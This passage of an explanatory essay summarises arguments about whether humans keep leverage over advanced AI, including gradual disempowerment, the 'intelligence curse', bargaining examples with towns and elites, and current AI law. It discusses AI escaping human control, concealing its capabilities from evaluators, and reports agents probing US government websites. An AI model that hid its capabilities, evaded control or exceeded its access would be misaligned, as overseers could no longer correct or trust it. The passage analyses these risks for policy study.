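Humans might still be able to check something simpler than a mind, such as a small program that an AI writes to control access to a store of computing power. The AI could also write a proof that the program releases the power only under agreed conditions, and people could check the proof, just as they can check the factors of a 300-digit number. But the proof would cover only the program. It wouldn't stop the AI from building more computers elsewhere, and nobody knows how to write "leave people in peace" as a condition that a program can test.

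### Losing protection without a hostile AI

All of these proposals assume that people will notice when they need to bargain. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose their protection without any such moment. In Mohseni's summary, states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human work and thought. Automation removes that reliance, and each step can be sensible for whoever takes it. A company might replace its accountants to save money, and a ministry might let an AI draft its rules because the AI makes fewer mistakes.

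Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), whose title refers to the "resource curse" of countries that depend on oil revenue. Mohseni cites research by the political scientist Michael Ross, who found that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If a quarter of workers strike for a year, it loses about 20% of its revenue. If wage taxes supply only 4% because AI companies pay nearly all the rest, it loses 1%. The government can then ignore the strikers, even if every official and AI system obeys the law.

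Norway shows that oil wealth doesn't always have this effect. It was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it saves much of the income in a public fund. This supports the case for settling who owns AI's output before the money arrives. But Norway's government still needs Norwegian teachers, soldiers and engineers, so its example doesn't show whether good institutions would survive if nobody's work was needed.

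Even while AI still needs something from humans, most people may not benefit. Suppose three identical towns can each supply the technicians an AI needs. Each town had 50 units before AI and would have 20 if it made no deal. The AI would pay 1,000 if it had to, but it needs only one town. If one town asks for 40, another can offer 39, and they undercut each other until the price reaches 20. According to Mohseni's Proposition 8, this happens however badly the AI needs the work. Only those who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere have leverage, so the towns would have to bargain together to have any.

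The owners of advanced chip factories or data centres could be in a much stronger position. In an example Mohseni computes, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. This elite stays better off than before AI, even if the AI doesn't care about them at all, until independence passes 0.92. To do the same, the other 95% need alignment (α) of 0.81 when independence is only 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. Mohseni assumes that this majority has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. If it matched the elite on both, it would need no alignment when independence is 0.5.

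Governments that restrict access to computing power may preserve human leverage over AI while making most people depend on whoever controls that access. That group could use its position to secure protections for everyone or only for itself.

### What current law binds

Current rules apply to the people and companies that build AI. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that supply or use AI systems, and regulators can fine companies that don't comply. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. California already requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. These laws work because companies have money to lose and control the systems they sell, so fines would not restrain an AI that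 no company controls.

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Calls to slow down are more directly relevant to the commitment problem, because a slower shift in power is easier to bargain over. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Of these, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, a step OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match. Outside evaluators could make it harder to conceal what a model can do, though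 they would face the hiding problem in Mohseni's Proposition 6.

Companies can still pause AI development. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. But in February 2026, as Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Competition gave Anthropic a reason to change the pledge, and it could do so because it had made the pledge to itself.

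A law might still have effects after nobody can enforce it, through the AI systems developers built while it was in force. If regulators had required developers to train AI systems to respect people's property and refusals, and the training had worked, those systems might go on doing so after the regulators had lost all power over them. Present rules mostly require plans, reports and audits, and set no standard for how an AI that humans could no longer control should treat people.
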